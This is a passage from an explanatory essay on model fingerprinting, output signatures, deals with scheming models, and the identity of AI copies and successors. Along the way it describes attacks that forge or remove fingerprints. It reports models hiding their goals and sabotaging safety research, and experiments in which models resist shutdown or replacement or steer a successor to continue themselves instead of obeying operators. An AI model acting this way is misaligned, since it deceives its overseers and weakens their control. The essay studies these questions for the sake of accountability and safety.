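or about one in 22,000. A model that still gives each secret answer 90% of the time passes almost every time. These are good odds for checking a single suspect, but a developer who screened 100,000 unrelated models would expect four or five false matches.

The calculation also assumes that the developer fixed the questions before seeing how the model answers. An impostor could keep inventing sets of questions until one matched by chance, which would take about 22,000 attempts. A faster way would be to look for questions that the model already answers with a phrase from the list, record the answers, and combine the questions into new sets on a laptop. Each required answer would then have a one in 256 chance of matching the recorded one, and about one set in 1,500 would have two matches.

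Russinovich and colleagues call forgery computationally infeasible because the chance of guessing all *k* answers is at most (1/256)ᵏ. For ten questions that is one in 2⁸⁰, which would defeat this search, but their test requires only two matches. Even if it required five, an impostor would need to try only about four billion sets, which an ordinary computer can do.

The hash fixes the answers but doesn't establish when someone wrote the questions. To show that they predate the model's release, a developer can publish a commitment in a public log beforehand, consisting of a hash of the questions and the answer list. An impostor who started searching after the release would have no entry from before it.

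The published scheme doesn't include this step. In a dispute, Russinovich and colleagues favour whoever can show their fingerprints on the earliest public version of the model. This rule defeats a firm that fine-tunes someone else's model and adds its own fingerprints, because the original model doesn't have them, but it doesn't stop an impostor who runs the search described above on the original.

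### What survives a change

The table shows how many fingerprints remained after ordinary changes to the weights. Merging combines the weights of two models, in the simplest case by averaging them.

| Reported by | Model | Fingerprints inserted | Change | Fingerprints remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Mistral 7B | 1,024 | Fine-tuning on 50,000 instructions | 712 (70%) |
| Cheng and colleagues | Mistral 7B | 8,192 | The same | 1,171 (14%) |
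| Nasery and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | Fine-tuning on the same instructions | 77% |
| Nasery and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 8,192 | The same | Over 60% |
| Nasery and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | Merging in equal parts with the chat version of Llama | 61% |
| Nasery and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | Merging, with the fingerprinted model making up one fifth | About 10% |

Quantisation does much less damage. When Russinovich and colleagues rounded the weights of their fingerprinted models to 8 bits, the probability of the secret answers fell by less than 2.5% for every model and by less than 0.5% for most. Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on medical conversations had more effect. Afterwards, a tester needed up to 25 attempts for a 99% chance of getting two correct answers, though one or two were enough in most of the tests.

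The fingerprints reduce the models' ability only slightly. Nasery and colleagues put 24,576 fingerprints into Llama-3.1-8B without a significant drop in its average score on six standard tests. When they fingerprinted models from the Mistral and Gemma families, scores fell by about 5%.

The protective measures preserve more of the model's ability, but fewer fingerprints survive fine-tuning. With 1,024 fingerprints and the protective measures, Llama-3.1-8B scored 61.1 on the six tests and kept 77% of its fingerprints after fine-tuning. Without the measures, it scored 58.0 and kept 97.1%. Fingerprints made from random answers to English questions did worse on both counts, with a score of 55.8 and 8.9% survival even with the protective measures.

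The large numbers are useful because a developer has to recognise a descendant that has forgotten many of its answers. Nasery and colleagues choose each answer at random from three candidates, so in the worst case an unrelated model could match a third of them by luck. They prove that the chance of a false match is at most

exp(−(2/*M*) × (*m* − *M*/3)²)

for *M* questions when the developer requires *m* matches. If a model has kept 60% of its fingerprints, ten questions would give six matches, and the formula allows a false match up to 24% of the time. With 100 questions and 60 matches, the limit is less than one in a million.

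Russinovich and colleagues found that a model fingerprinted with Nasery and colleagues' default settings gave fewer than 10% of the secret answers when told to answer in an unusual style. Another setting raised this to about 90%, but the model then no longer reliably followed its system prompt on ordinary questions.

### Removal, and the cost of checking

Most of these tests involved no attempt to remove the fingerprints. Deliberate attacks are much more effective. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) reports a 95% success rate against Chain & Hash on a model with 128 fingerprints, while reducing the model's usefulness by less than 6%.

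An operator can also have a second model reword every answer. In one test by Russinovich and colleagues, this left only two matches out of ten, the minimum needed to pass. They point out that the rewording is expensive, and that an operator with a good enough second model could use it instead of the stolen one. Still, a failed test doesn't prove that a model is unrelated.

Each successful test also uses up a fingerprint, because the operator sees the question and can then block it. Cheng and colleagues plan to use each pair only once, and Nasery and colleagues assume that a pair becomes public as soon as someone tests it. Chain & Hash is worse because an ownership claim reveals the whole set. Anyone could then train the revealed pairs into an unrelated model, and later matches would prove nothing. A developer who expects several disputes should therefore prepare several sets and commit to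 each separately.

Cheng and colleagues suggest replacing the list of pairs with a secret rule. The developer would label some words "red" and others "green", and train the model to give one answer when a question contains more green words than red and another answer when it doesn't. The developer could then keep writing new test questions, but an operator who saw enough of them might work out the rule.

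A developer who supplies a model to many operators can give each copy different fingerprints to find out whose leaked. But three operators could evade this by putting every question to all three of their copies and refusing to answer whenever the copies disagree. Nasery and colleagues therefore put each fingerprint into a random selection of the copies, so that any three are likely to share some. In a simulation with 2,048 copies and each fingerprint in about 24% of them, this method almost always identified at least one of three cheating operators once there were more than 2,048 fingerprints in total, or about 500 per copy.

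### A mark that nobody planted

Some marks occur naturally. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) identifies models by a geometric pattern in their output probabilities that comes from how almost all language models compute those probabilities.

Just before a model scores the possible next tokens, it rescales its hidden state, a list of *d* numbers, to a fixed length, so every hidden state lies on the surface of a sphere. The last layer then multiplies the hidden state by a fixed grid of weights to get a score for each token. This stretches and turns the sphere into an ellipse (strictly, a many-dimensional ellipsoid) whose shape depends on those weights.

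Suppose *d* is 2 and the rescaled hidden state is (0.6, 0.8). Its length is 1, because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. If the last layer doubles the first number and leaves the second unchanged, the scores are (1.2, 0.8). Every pair of scores (*a*, *b*) from this model then satisfies

(*a*/2)² + *b*² = 1

The scores (1.2, 0.9) give 1.17 instead of 1, so they can't have come from the example model. For a real model, the verifier works backwards from the probabilities, undoes the last layer and checks whether the result has length 1.

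Finlayson and colleagues tested Olmo 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and GPT-oss. Each model's outputs were always closest to its own ellipse, by several orders of magnitude. The check also distinguished the final version of Olmo 2 from a checkpoint saved shortly before the end of training. A single output token is enough, but the verifier needs the probabilities for thousands of possible tokens. Written text alone doesn't contain the mark, so an auditor who has only A's report can't use this check.

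To forge the mark with the methods known today, an outsider would have to reconstruct the ellipse by querying the model. The number of queries grows roughly as *d*³ log *d* and the computing time as *d*⁶. Finlayson and colleagues did this for a tiny model with a *d* of 64. A typical model with 8 billion weights has a *d* of 4,096, 64 times larger. By these formulas, the attack would take about 520,000 times as many queries and about 69 billion times as much computing time.

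They call the mark "forgery-resistant" rather than unforgeable because they can't rule out a shortcut. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) proposes a related mark based on the order in which a model ranks tokens, and also describes forging outputs as an open question for both methods. An outsider could also save genuine probabilities from one conversation and present them as part of another, since the check doesn't involve the question.

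Only someone who knows the ellipse can check the mark, and anyone who knows it can also fake it. Finlayson and colleagues compare it to message authentication, in which two parties share one secret key. The developer of a closed model could give an auditor the ellipse without revealing the rest of the weights, and the auditor could then recognise the model's outputs. But the auditor couldn't prove to a court that the outputs came from the model, because either of them could have made up the probabilities. With an open model, everyone has the last layer and can forge the mark.

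Planted fingerprints are meant to survive fine-tuning, while the ellipse changes with any adjustment to the shape of the last layer. The ellipse is therefore better for telling two versions of a model apart but worse for showing that they are related. It can't detect updates that leave the last layer unchanged.

### Descent is not a signature

Suppose A is an open model whose developer committed to a set of fingerprints before releasing it. A firm later publishes B and claims to have trained it from scratch. An auditor asks B 100 of the secret questions, and B gives the secret answer to 60 of them. Unless the pairs leaked, this is strong evidence that B descends from A. This test works even though the firm has hidden the connection, whereas CoSAI's signed family trees contain only what each firm chooses to declare.

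The same test can't show that A approved the sentence "I found no faults in B", because the developer fixed the secret answers during training, and a signature has to cover a message that somebody chooses later. When a model answers "final" to the question about documentation, that shows only where its weights came from.

Fingerprints fail the exclusive control test because anyone with a copy of the fingerprinted model can produce the secret answers, and anyone who knows the prompt-answer pairs can train them into a different model.

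They do somewhat better on model binding. A match shows that A or one of its relatives answered that question, but not which one. It also doesn't show which model gave the service's other answers, so an operator could run A for some customers and the cheaper model C for the rest.

Two copies with the same fingerprints look identical on the single history test. If each operator's copy has different fingerprints, they can show whose copy is running, but that operator can still start two instances of it and collect conflicting statements.

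As for continuity, successors usually inherit fingerprints without anyone deciding that they should, and often too many successors inherit them. If a thousand firms fine-tuned A, all thousand models might give A's secret answers. A successor can also have several parents. Cheng and colleagues merged four models with 256 fingerprints each, and the merged model gave all 1,024 secret answers when the questions were in ordinary English. If the original models had made conflicting promises, the fingerprints wouldn't show which ones the merged model should keep. A developer could also fine-tune A until most of its fingerprints were gone and still present the result to the auditor as A.

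## A promise made by one model: which copies and successors it binds

Some AI safety researchers want to make deals with models that may be misaligned (pursuing goals their developers didn't intend). The model would promise to do something, and humans would promise to pay for it. Fingerprints can show that one model descends from another, but the parties also need to know which copies and descendants must keep the promise and which of them gets the money.

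### The terms of a deal

*Making deals with early schemers*, published by the AI safety group Redwood Research in June 2025, is about models that hide their goals and behave well only because humans are watching. An early schemer is too weak to have much chance of seizing power, and it can expect a more capable model with different goals to replace it soon, so it might get more from a deal than from staying hidden.

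Suppose model A is an early schemer, and its developer offers these terms:

1. A reveals what it has been hiding, for example by pointing out a security hole that it left in the company's code.
2. For the next year, A stops sabotaging the safety research it works on.
3. The developer gives $1 million to a foundation for A's benefit. The foundation's trustees have a duty to represent the models that have made deals.
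4. Most of the money stays in escrow until investigators can judge whether A kept its side. A and the trustees then decide how to spend it, as long as the spending isn't harmful.

The foundation is necessary because a model isn't a legal person and can't sue. Nardo (2025), in *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, suggests using individuals instead. The developer would sign contracts with several people whom the model trusts, and each would promise to spend the money as the model asks. A court could make the developer pay those people, but couldn't make them keep their promise to the model. (Another possible recipient is a company run by an AI, as in *How to Count AIs* (2026).)

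### Who accepted?

One instance of A reads the offer and replies "I accept", and its enclave signs the reply with A's key. At that moment the developer may be running thousands of other instances that haven't seen the offer. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) contrasts today's chatbots with Samantha, the AI in a Spike Jonze film, who knows how many conversations she is having at once. Chatbot instances don't share such knowledge, so the one that accepted can't consult the others or tell them what it agreed to.

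Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* concedes that it isn't clear what counts as an individual here. It could be the weights, one instance with its prompt, or a larger system of many instances. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, define several things that a model could mean by "I". Applied to A's deal, their definitions give very different results:

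| What "I" refers to | Who has to keep the promise | Who is owed the money after the developer fine-tunes A into B |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Every copy of A | A's old weights, if anyone kept them |
| The instance | Only the instance that accepted | That instance, if it is still running |
| The model family | Every copy, and every successor in the series | The family, which now includes B |
| The goal | Any system pursuing the same goal | B, if it still has that goal |

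The deal could specify which copies and successors it binds. "Every instance running A's exact weights" is the easiest definition to check, because a hash identifies the weights, but the developer could then escape the deal by changing a single weight. A deal that binds a whole model family is harder to escape, but the family is harder to define, and B might have to keep a promise it would never have made.

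Copying causes fewer problems for the payment than for the promise, because the foundation holds one sum however many copies exist. But the trustees have to ask some instance of A how to spend the money. If the developer chooses the instance and writes the prompt, the developer could look for an instance that would give the money back. The trustees should therefore record A's wishes when it accepts, and keep the weights and the full context so that they can question the same instance again.

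### Paying for evidence

The first thing A offers is easy to check. If A points to a security hole, the developer's engineers can test it that afternoon, regardless of which instance pointed it out or whether any other instance agrees. A signature would add almost nothing.

A confession alone is weaker evidence but still has some value. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out that a model that claims to be misaligned in return for payment must be dishonest, misaligned or mistaken about its own goals. Models may also confess for no particular reason, so Redwood Research would pay only those that turn out to have been scheming.

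A signature on the confession could help an outside auditor, who might otherwise suspect the developer of inventing it. But the auditor would also need an attestation and the whole prompt, in case the prompt contained an instruction for A to confess.

Paying for evidence can also encourage the wrong behaviour. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes a hypothetical offer of $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming. A model could respond by scheming more and saving the evidence. A single payment for everything A did before the offer would avoid this, at least the first time.

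### Paying for a year of good behaviour

A's second promise is about what other instances will do later. The signature records that one instance agreed, but it doesn't affect how the others compute their outputs.

The other instances first have to learn about the deal. Redwood Research suggests A could write a summary for the developer to put at the start of later prompts. The developer could also train A on documents about the deal, which Redwood Research considers the best option in practice. Both methods depend on the developer, which could describe the terms inaccurately. A signed copy of the agreement would help only if a later instance could check the signature itself.

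Even a well-informed instance may not cooperate if a single breach by any instance would cancel the whole payment. If 5,000 instances work on safety research and each independently has a 99.9% chance of keeping the promise, the chance that they all keep it is less than 1%. Every instance could therefore expect the payment to be lost and would have little reason to keep the promise. The deal would work better if the payment fell in proportion to the number or seriousness of the breaches.

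Copies could monitor one another, but this works only if most are reliable. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models a population of AIs that supplies its own monitors. In the model, misaligned variants die out while they are rare but take over beyond a tipping point, because their spread leaves fewer reliable monitors.

Redwood Research would postpone the final judgement until investigators have better tools for reading a model's motives. They could then search the stored weights and logs for signs of sabotage. This gives A a reason to behave now, if it cares about what happens later.

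The withheld money and the records enforce this deal. The most useful signature is probably the developer's own, on a copy of the offer in a public log, because the foundation could later use it to prove what the developer had promised.

### Models without settled aims

A model that makes a promise may not have a single set of aims. Redwood Research considers a model that schemes in some contexts and only chases high scores on its current task in others. The scheming persona might accept a deal, and the other might ignore it. A model's aims can also drift over months of use, even if nobody retrains it. In reply to a commenter's question, Nardo agreed that current models aren't anything like the lasting agents that such a contract requires.

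One reply is that how consistent a model has to be depends on what humans want from the deal. One instance can provide evidence of misalignment in a single conversation, while useful research may take many instances several weeks. A promise never to seize power is of little use unless nearly every instance keeps it whenever the stakes are high. Alexa Pan, who studies these deals at Redwood Research, told Transformer that models need only "act like they're able to make deals". On this view, an offer is a kind of prompt, and it works if the model behaves better than it would have without the offer.

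This is convincing for small, immediate exchanges, but it means one instance can't bind the rest. The developer would have to make each instance its own offer, which means thousands of small deals instead of one.

The developer could handle drift similarly, by making short deals and renewing them. It could also buy a month of honest work from A, train a replacement on that work and retire A. A would presumably want more money for this, since it would be helping to make itself obsolete.

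The kind of model best suited to a long deal also poses a risk. To trust an offer, A has to know enough about AI research to judge how easily its developer could have faked the evidence. A model that knows this much probably also knows which parts of its own work the developer can't check, and could keep sabotaging those parts.

### How a developer can get the answer it wants

Even if A had stable aims, its developer would have far more power over its consent than one party to a contract normally has over the other's. The developer would have several ways to get A's signature even if an enclave kept A's key sealed.

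It can control what A believes. Transformer describes an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offered Claude 3 Opus a way to object to its training. Some versions of the offer included up to $4,000 for causes of the model's choice. Claude accepted a deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers did donate $4,000. The money made no more difference than the chance to raise the objection with Fish, who is responsible for model welfare at Anthropic.

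The researchers kept their main promises, but Redwood Research acknowledges that the prompt contained false statements about how Anthropic trained its models. Claude learned the full story only after it asked to speak to Fish. A signature on that acceptance and an attestation of the weights would both have been genuine, but neither would have shown that the model had misunderstood its situation.

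The developer can also ask repeatedly. If each fresh instance has a 5% chance of accepting a bad offer, the chance that at least one of 60 accepts is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

The developer keeps the one signed acceptance and deletes the 59 refusals. It could also use the reruns to bargain, starting at $1,000 and offering each new instance a little more until one agrees. The developer would learn the lowest price A would accept, while each instance of A would think it was hearing the first offer. The foundation could limit this by running the negotiation itself and publishing the number of attempts with the result.

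Finally, the developer can change A. It could train A until A accepts the deal, or make A more agreeable by altering the numbers inside the network during a conversation (steering). After the deal, it could train A to deny having agreed, or to break the promise so that the developer doesn't have to pay.

Redwood Research objects to such methods if they work by giving the model false beliefs, but would accept some that help it take a true offer seriously. Forethought thinks there should be limits but doesn't know what they should be. The line is hard to draw because models' answers, like people's, depend on how a question is phrased, and there is no neutral phrasing that would reveal A's "real" answer. Acceptance in 58 of 60 varied attempts would be better evidence of consent than a single signature.

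### Passwords for honest offers

Models have good reason to distrust offers, since researchers routinely test them with invented scenarios. According to Redwood Research, researchers in one earlier experiment offered a model something close to a deal for confessing, then didn't follow through when it did.

Redwood Research proposes that a company choose a password, which it calls an "honesty string", and never lie to a model in a conversation that contains it. Forethought has drafted a full policy along these lines for an imaginary company. Text between two special tags has to be honest, and the policy protects the tags in several ways:

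- Only named administrators may use them, and a filter removes them from everyone else's messages.
- The company trains its models to recognise the real tags and doesn't train them to trust fake ones.
- A compliance officer reviews every use and publishes a report each quarter.
- Employees may blow the whistle on violations without punishment.

The policy has two exceptions. False statements may appear between the tags in pretraining data, such as web pages where people discuss the policy. The company may also use the tags to deceive a model when testing its resistance to attack, but only if it has taught that model not to rely on them.

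The filter protects A from customers who pretend to be its developer, but no technical measure stops the developer from putting a false statement between the tags. The developer could also secretly train a copy of A to accept a different password, or to treat a nonexistent policy as real. The copy would have no unaltered memory to check this training against.

A cryptographic key seems better than a password, because a model could check a signature without learning anything that a thief could reuse. Redwood Research knows of no scheme that would let a language model check one within its own computation. The model would have to call an outside program, and the developer could fake the program's answer. Forethought sees the same weakness in publishing a hash of a secret password.

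Goldwasser and colleagues' classifier checks signatures without outside help, but whoever holds the weights can replace the public key inside them. And if the developer has the signing key, a valid signature only proves that the offer came from the developer, whom A has reason to doubt. A signature would be more useful if the foundation held the key and signed only offers it had investigated.

Forethought and Redwood Research rely more on publicity. If a company announces its policy early, people will discuss it online, and later models will be trained on those discussions. A capable model might recognise that the discussions are too varied and numerous to be fake. Web browsing would give the model more evidence, although Redwood Research notes that a determined developer could pause the model after each request and write a false page to match.

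Nardo thinks that models with wide access to the outside world are the hardest to fool, since an email from a trusted person is easier to forge than a video call, but such models are also harder to monitor. Nardo now believes that most of the credibility will come from particular people who are known to keep their promises, and less from legal and cryptographic mechanisms. That seems right until someone can give a model an independent way to check what it reads.

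### Saved weights

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of every model it uses heavily internally from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic also interviews models before retirement and records their preferences about future models, though it doesn't promise to act on them.

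The commitment most clearly protects a party that consists of weights. If the developer of model A had made the same commitment, fine-tuning A into B wouldn't destroy A, and investigators could later run A again to examine its motives or ask it how to spend its money.

The commitment protects an instance much less, because it covers weights and interview records but doesn't mention ordinary conversations. Nobody could restore the instance that signed without the context in which A accepted the deal. Under Forethought's draft, the company would keep prompts and contexts from experiments that deceive a model, so that it could later compensate the model in the state in which the model made its decision.

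Keeping a model's weights also doesn't keep the model in use. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 is due to leave the company's developer service on 30 November 2026. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users. It also gave the model a newsletter, because the model had asked in its interview for somewhere to share its "musings". Anthropic's staff review the essays and post them by hand, so readers have to trust the company that the model wrote them.

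In the same interview, Opus 3 said it hoped that its "spark" would "endure in some form" in future models. That sounds as if it identifies more with a lineage or a character than with a file of weights. Anthropic warns that such answers can depend on the context and on how much the model trusts the company, so this one is weak evidence of what Opus 3 would want preserved.

A developer acting in bad faith can also make use of saved weights, because it can keep rerunning A for as long as it has them. The trustees might ask for a second copy so that the developer isn't the only one who can question A, but that would give a thief another place to steal the weights from.

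### Do models treat a copy as themselves?

Which copies a model regards as itself might settle which copies its promise binds. Hao and Ho tested this on five open models. They fine-tuned a separate version of each model for each meaning of "I", using 1,200 short question-and-answer dialogues per meaning. The dialogues defined what the model was and when it would end, but contained no preferences or goals.

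The researchers then told each version that an identical system was running elsewhere and asked it whether that system was itself. They also proposed to shut the model down and give its work either to the identical system or to an unrelated one.

| What training taught the model to mean by "I" | Answered that the copy "is me" | Accepted replacement by the copy | Accepted replacement by an unrelated model |
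|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the original models) | Under 1% | 47% | 58% |
| Its weights | 70% | 74% | 18% |
| Its model family | 39% | 74% | 28% |
| Its goal | 80% | 95% | 52% |
| Its preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% |
| This instance | 0% | 11% | 5% |

The models that identified with their weights mostly accepted shutdown if the same weights survived elsewhere. When a proposal would delete every copy, they refused 45 percentage points more often than the original models did. So a model's belief that it is the last copy can greatly affect how it responds to shutdown, but the effect depends on what the model has learned to identify as itself.

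Training also affected how the models would treat successors. When asked to configure a more capable successor, the original models chose to make it follow the human operator 96% of the time. The versions trained to identify with a family, a goal or preferences did so less than half the time, and chose about as often to make the successor a continuation of themselves. A promise by one of these retrained models to build an obedient successor would need careful checking.

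All of these results come from multiple-choice answers to imaginary situations. Nobody gave the models a real chance to copy themselves or resist shutdown. Hao and Ho also trained each version only once. The answers show that a model can apply a definition of itself consistently, but not that it has a self to protect or that one copy would keep another's promise when that meant giving something up.

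More lifelike tests have the same limitation. Anthropic reports that in fictional scenarios Claude Opus 4 argued against its replacement, especially when the new model didn't share its values. But developers can train such arguments into a model. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models fine-tuned to argue against shutdown by citing lost context and unfinished work. In one later test, a judge scored such a model 8 out of 10 for self-preservation, although it only argued its case and didn't refuse or deceive anyone.

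A's own view of which copies its promise binds is poor evidence, because the developer can change that view by training A on about a thousand short dialogues. Before the deal, the developer could train A to believe that every copy has to keep the promise. When the payment came due, the developer could train A to identify only with the current instance. A would then tell the trustees that the party they owed had ceased to exist when the conversation in which it signed ended.

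## Placing the identity outside the model: algorithmic corporations and persistent agent records

The party to a deal could be something other than the model, such as a company that owns the signing key or a record that passes from one model to the next. The model would do the work, as an employee would, and the people making the deal would not have to settle which copies of the model a promise binds.

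In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib develop the legal version of this approach. They want the law to create "algorithmic corporations", or A-corps, which humans would own and AIs would run.

### Which human, and which AIs?

Their opening story is set in 2030. A user lets an AI assistant speed up a slow home internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model, and sends out a group of cheap open models to examine nearby routers. Three months later the FBI comes to the user's door because one of these AIs has been using a defence contractor's network. The cheap models no longer exist, and nobody recognises the build number in the logs.

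To find someone to hold responsible, the investigators need a link from each action by an AI to a human who answers for it. Arbel and colleagues call this *thin identity*, and banks keep a similar link when they check who their customers are. *Thick identity* is more ambitious because it sorts the AIs themselves into lasting units that each pursue a coherent set of goals.

They argue that thin identity isn't enough, for the same reason that the law doesn't punish only the employer when a shop worker commits murder. The employer may have had no way of knowing about the plan, while the worker knew and could have chosen not to carry it out. Likewise, even a careful user can't foresee every decision an AI agent will make, so the law also needs a way to deter the agent. Deterrence only requires the agent to change its behaviour when an action becomes more damaging to its goals, not to be conscious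 or feel fear.

The penalty also has to reach the right agent. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whenever either of them does something wrong.

- If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. The law has to treat the twins as two agents.
- If both twins are happy as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crimes and give Betty her property so that no court can seize it. The law has to treat them as one agent and punish both.

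The twins have two bodies in both cases, so the right count depends on their goals. Similarly, two instances of model A resemble the indifferent twins if each wants to complete its own task, and the devoted twins if each only wants somebody to do the task. Their weights have the same hash either way, so the count can't be determined from the hash.

### From the owner to the smallest subagent

An A-corp could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its owners would have to be identifiable humans, and would normally risk only what they had invested. Courts could make them pay more if they had left the A-corp with too little money to cover the harm it might do, or had mixed its money with their own. Authority would pass down from the owner as follows:

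1. The owner registers the A-corp and gives its master signing key to an AI manager. A public registry lists the matching public key.
2. The manager can use the master key for anything the A-corp may lawfully do. It can also issue tokens with narrower powers to other AIs. In one example, a token lets an instance inspect network settings but not change them, and another allows purchases of up to $100.
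3. A subordinate AI presents its token with each request. The bank or supplier checks the signature against the registry and makes sure that the request is within the token's limits.
4. If something goes wrong, investigators trace the token back to the master key, the A-corp and the owner.

Browsers already check websites in much the same way, and companies already issue limited credentials to AI agents. The new part is a legal rule that an action counts as the A-corp's if and only if it carries the A-corp's certificate. An ordinary company can sometimes argue that an employee acted outside their job, but an A-corp couldn't argue this about its AIs, because they would have no legal existence apart from it. Courts would therefore never have to decide whether today's manager is the same AI as yesterday's.

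The registry doesn't exist yet. Arbel and colleagues point to laws in Wyoming and Tennessee that already recognise organisations governed by software, but they advise against building A-corps on a blockchain, because blockchains are designed for anonymity and A-corps are meant to name their owners. They also doubt that voluntary registration would be enough, because some people, such as a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car, never chose to deal with the AI, and others, such as money launderers, prefer not to know who their partners are. They think the law should eventually require AIs that act in public to be registered, and require businesses to check the registration.

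### Why a manager would choose like-minded colleagues

Registration provides thin identity directly. Thick identity is supposed to emerge without anyone having to look inside the AIs, through the following argument:

1. Whatever an AI agent's goals are, it needs resources to pursue them, above all computing power.
2. The AIs in an A-corp hold their resources through the A-corp.
3. An AI with broad permissions could spend those resources on different goals, or break the law and expose them to seizure. The manager that granted the permissions would have no legal remedy.
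4. Managers will therefore give broad permissions only to AIs that they are confident share their goals, and narrow permissions to everyone else.
5. Managers that choose badly will run their A-corps out of money. The surviving A-corps will each behave like one agent with coherent goals, so a fine on an A-corp will deter the AIs that control it.

Suppose two instances of the same model have different prompts, one to book a flight to Istanbul and the other to book one to Copenhagen. The Istanbul instance holds the master key. It might start by letting the other instance research taxi prices, and extend its permissions if the work is good. An exact copy of the Istanbul instance seems safer to work with, unless the original's goal is to make the booking itself, in which case the copy would compete with it and have the same skills.

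Steps 1 to 4 are sensible economics, although the manager has to judge other AIs' goals correctly, which humans can't yet do. Arbel and colleagues accept that managers will make mistakes, so they rely on step 5, which is weaker. Human firms survive for decades with departments that want different things, because a firm only has to cover its costs. An A-corp could also last for years as a bargain between rival AIs. A fine might then deter one faction but not another, as when Anna takes the blame for Betty.

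There is little evidence on whether language models sort themselves by goals. Arbel and colleagues offer an online simulation in which models respond to changing legal penalties, but it tests only whether they react to incentives.

They do reply to the worry that an A-corp could behave well until it was powerful enough to turn on humans. They argue that courts could see and seize its wealth, that lawful trade would give it something to lose, and that other A-corps would have reasons to defend the legal order they profit from. These are real advantages over AIs that gather resources in secret, but they give less protection against an AI that can do all the harm it wants before any court acts.

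### Stolen keys, spare keys and retrained managers

If a thief steals a subordinate's token, the manager can revoke it. A stolen master key is far more serious because, under the A-corp's own legal rule, whoever signs with that key is acting as the A-corp. The thief could sell its assets or settle its lawsuits. Arbel and colleagues expect managers to guard the key closely because so much depends on it, but they don't explain how an owner could cancel a stolen master key or whether a court could undo what the thief had signed. A practical law would need an emergency procedure, perhaps one that lets the owner ask the registry to suspend the key, though the owner could also use it to stop an honest manager.

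The owner could also copy the master key before handing it over, which Arbel and colleagues don't discuss either. Suppose A's developer owns the A-corp that A manages, and uses its spare copy to sign the false statement "I found no faults in B". Thin identity still works, because the statement can be traced to the developer. Thick identity fails, because if a court fines the A-corp for the statement, the fine reduces the resources available to A, which did nothing wrong and couldn't have prevented it. Generating the master key inside an enclave would help, as long as the enclave's protection holds.

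An owner can take the A-corp's money without a secret key. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that an owner who dislikes how the AIs spend it could pay everything out as dividends and close the A-corp. They reply that the owner of a profitable A-corp might prefer to let its AIs spend some of the profits on their own goals, as a kind of salary. That is plausible, but it means the AIs control the resources in step 2 only as long as the owner finds them useful.

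Fine-tuning the manager creates a different problem, because a developer can change the manager's goals without changing the A-corp or its master key. The A-corp continues, as a company does after a change of director, but it may pursue different goals. Arbel and colleagues suggest that AIs in an A-corp may come to treat its survival as their own, so that replacing an instance wouldn't matter if the A-corp kept pursuing the same goals.

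Suppose manager A breaks a contract in May, its developer fine-tunes it into B in June, and a court orders the A-corp to pay in July. The payment reduces what B can do, but the prospect of it could have deterred A only if A cared how the A-corp would fare under B. A manager that expects retraining may even have a reason to spend the A-corp's money while it still can. Choosing its colleagues carefully doesn't solve this problem, because the manager can't control how its developer changes its weights. Arbel and colleagues list gradual replacement among the difficulties of counting AIs, but they don't resolve this case.

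An AI might also abandon a troubled A-corp and start again with another. Arbel and colleagues note that the costs of registering and funding a new A-corp would discourage AIs from creating one for every instance. They also promise to address the problem of criminals evading the law by switching identities, but none of the objections they then answer covers it.

### A record that outlives its model

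Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, describe a software counterpart to the A-corp. Their agent has three lasting parts:

- an identity record, which includes its name, relationships and values
- its memory, including commitments and unfinished work
- its "body", meaning its code, prompts, tools and policies

The model, the machine, the chat accounts and the product that runs the model, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, can all be replaced. If model A makes a promise and that promise is in the agent's memory when model B replaces A, the agent is still bound by it.

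The three lasting parts can change too. Memory grows, and developers revise the code, but every change has to leave a traceable history. Moving the agent to a new model or machine takes six steps:

1. The old installation stops accepting work and raises a counter called the authority epoch. Software that respects the counter now rejects any request with the old number.
2. It saves the identity record, the memory, the code version and any unfinished tasks.
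3. The migration software checks the saved files' hashes and history, and confirms that the new installation can do what the tasks require.
4. The new installation connects to its own model, accounts and credentials.
5. It loads the saved files but doesn't start work.
6. It runs final checks, takes a new and higher epoch number, and resumes the same tasks.

Authority passes to the new installation at one moment, in step 6, which Zhao and Zhao call the promotion point. Before then, the operator can return to the old installation after confirming that the new one isn't active. Afterwards, the old installation must stay locked, even if it reconnects to the network. For example, if the old installation exported its files with the number 5 and the new one's counter was at 2, the new number must be at least 6, so that a late request carrying the number 5 fails.

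A copied folder contains the agent's name and memories, so a model reading it may answer every question about the agent's past correctly. But Zhao and Zhao write that "copying memory does not copy authority". The copy can be a replica or the start of a new agent, but it can't speak as the original agent's sole continuation unless the people in charge promote it.

The researchers tested the design on an agent that was already in use. It moved from a laptop to a desktop and back, then from Codex to Claude Code, and finally from Slack to Telegram. Its identity record and memory kept the same hashes throughout, and all 22 of its past task numbers survived. In a separate series, fresh agents made five round trips between Codex and another system, Muse, and completed a small arithmetic task each time. The installations they left behind would not restart. The researchers also killed a program partway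 through a task. The agent recovered, finished the task once, and rejected a late reply meant for the first attempt.

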